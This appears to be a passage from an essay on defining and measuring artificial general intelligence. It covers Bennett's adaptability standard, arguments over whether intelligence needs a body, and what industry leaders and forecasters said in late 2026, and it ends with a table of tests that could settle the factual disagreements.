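*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) sets a more demanding standard. It defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, so a system that needs less data and energy to learn is more intelligent. An AGI is a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to choose and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

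Bennett also argues that it makes no sense to call software intelligent on its own, because the same program can succeed or fail depending on the machine that runs it and the world it acts in. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the harness.

Bennett predicted that large models trained like GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty. Newer models add reasoning and search, which Bennett considers a different and more promising design. Their success on unfamiliar games therefore doesn't refute the prediction, but it does weaken the case that language models as a group can't adapt. They still fall short of the full standard because, according to VentureBeat, human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies even for the November results.

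The standard may be too strict in one respect. Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus others. Astra can do things no scientist can, but it can't do some things a scientist can, such as repair a leaking laboratory pump. By this definition, neither is more adaptable, and the same is true of two human scientists with different skills. A single task that only people can do would keep a machine from matching them.

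### Bodies

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, and their main example is Stephen Hawking. Late in life he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They add that people who consider a body necessary apply this requirement only to AI.

Daniel Story replies that Chen and colleagues began with a definition based on what humans can do, and some of what humans do involves controlling movement. This reply works only if controlling movement counts as a cognitive task, which they can deny. Will Conner makes a better objection, that people who think a body matters usually care about getting feedback from the world and adjusting to it, and Hawking did this all his life.

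The argument often also relies on a comparison with remote workers, who do their whole job through a computer. The table compares all three cases.

| | Person paralysed as an adult | Remote worker | Text-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can handle objects now | Little or not at all | Yes, but the job doesn't need it | No |
| Can see and hear | Usually | Usually | No |
| Learned by handling things | Yes | Yes | No |
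| Gets feedback on its actions | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has tools |
| Remembers last month's work | Yes | Yes | Only from notes |

Hawking's case shows that someone can use general intelligence without moving much, but not that someone can acquire it that way, because he grew up able to walk, write and pick things up. People who have been severely paralysed since birth are a better test, and many of them are highly intelligent, so handling objects probably isn't necessary even for learning. But these people can usually see, hear and feel, and other people respond to what they do, so the example doesn't extend to a system that has only text.

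A text-only system can get feedback more easily than Conner's objection suggests. A model playing an ARC-AGI-3 game acts, receives the new grid as text and revises its theory of how the game works. If a body matters because it provides feedback, a connection to something that responds may be enough.

The remote worker is a fairer comparison for today's models, since both can read a screen, but a worker also has knowledge that never appeared on one. The philosopher and law professor Brian Leiter gives an example in a discussion on his blog, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (Leiter Reports, 2026). He says language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, which often leave out what influenced the judge. Law students have bodies too, so experience of the courts seems to matter more here than having a body.

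### Where leading figures stand in late 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has made the strongest claims. In the spring, he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models would reach AGI. At Astra's launch in September, he said that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

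The Australian magazine Information Age collected other reactions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, wrote that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an irrelevant marketing term, though he thought it was "sort of" here or at least close. The AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also said that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. ARC Prize, whose test Brockman had cited, declined to call Astra AGI.

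OpenAI's charter defines AGI as an autonomous system that does better than people at most economically valuable work. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, laws and what a society rewards. Under this definition, a change in the labour market could make a system an AGI even if the system itself stayed the same.

Google DeepMind's founders expect AGI in the near future. Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November. He uses the term for, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. Demis Hassabis said in January that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026), but later in the year he expected it within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three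 Years*). Yann LeCun still thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI.

Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and proposes an "Einstein Test" for it. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and test whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This avoids contamination, because the model couldn't have read the answer. A pass would be more informative than a failure. Nearly every physicist of 1911 would have failed too, so failing wouldn't show that a model is below human level. A model might also fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on.

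Outside forecasters are more cautious. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050, assuming it happens this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. These dates differ from Legg's partly because this milestone is much harder to reach than his. They may also be too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

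### Facts and definitions

Many of these disputes would continue even if everyone agreed about what models can do. No experiment can settle whether the standard should be a typical person or the best scientist, whether slow learning makes a system less intelligent, or whether physical skills count. People can only choose the definition that suits their purpose. An employer has good reason to care about learning on the job, while someone asking whether machines can think at all may not.

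Other disagreements are factual, and the table suggests what should change each side's mind. For the first, Marcus has already named a possible test in the ten tasks of his 2024 bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

| Question | Should persuade a sceptic | Should persuade a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Are models robust on open-ended work? | A model succeeds at most of the ten tasks | Models that do well on benchmarks keep failing when ordinary users set similar tasks |
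| Can notes replace lasting memory? | Over six months in a job, a model improves as much as a new employee | Its improvement stops after a few days, however good its notes are |
| Can models direct research? | A model chooses its own questions, and experts find the answers important | Models solve the problems people set but propose none that experts want to pursue |
| Can they go well beyond what people have written? | A model passes the Einstein Test | Models trained on plenty of older text can't make even the minor discoveries that followed |
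| Does text leave out too much? | A text-only model predicts judges' decisions as well as experienced lawyers do | More text stops helping, while images and practice still do |

The test of memory would be among the easiest to run. A company could give a model and a new employee the same job, let both keep notes, and count their mistakes each week.
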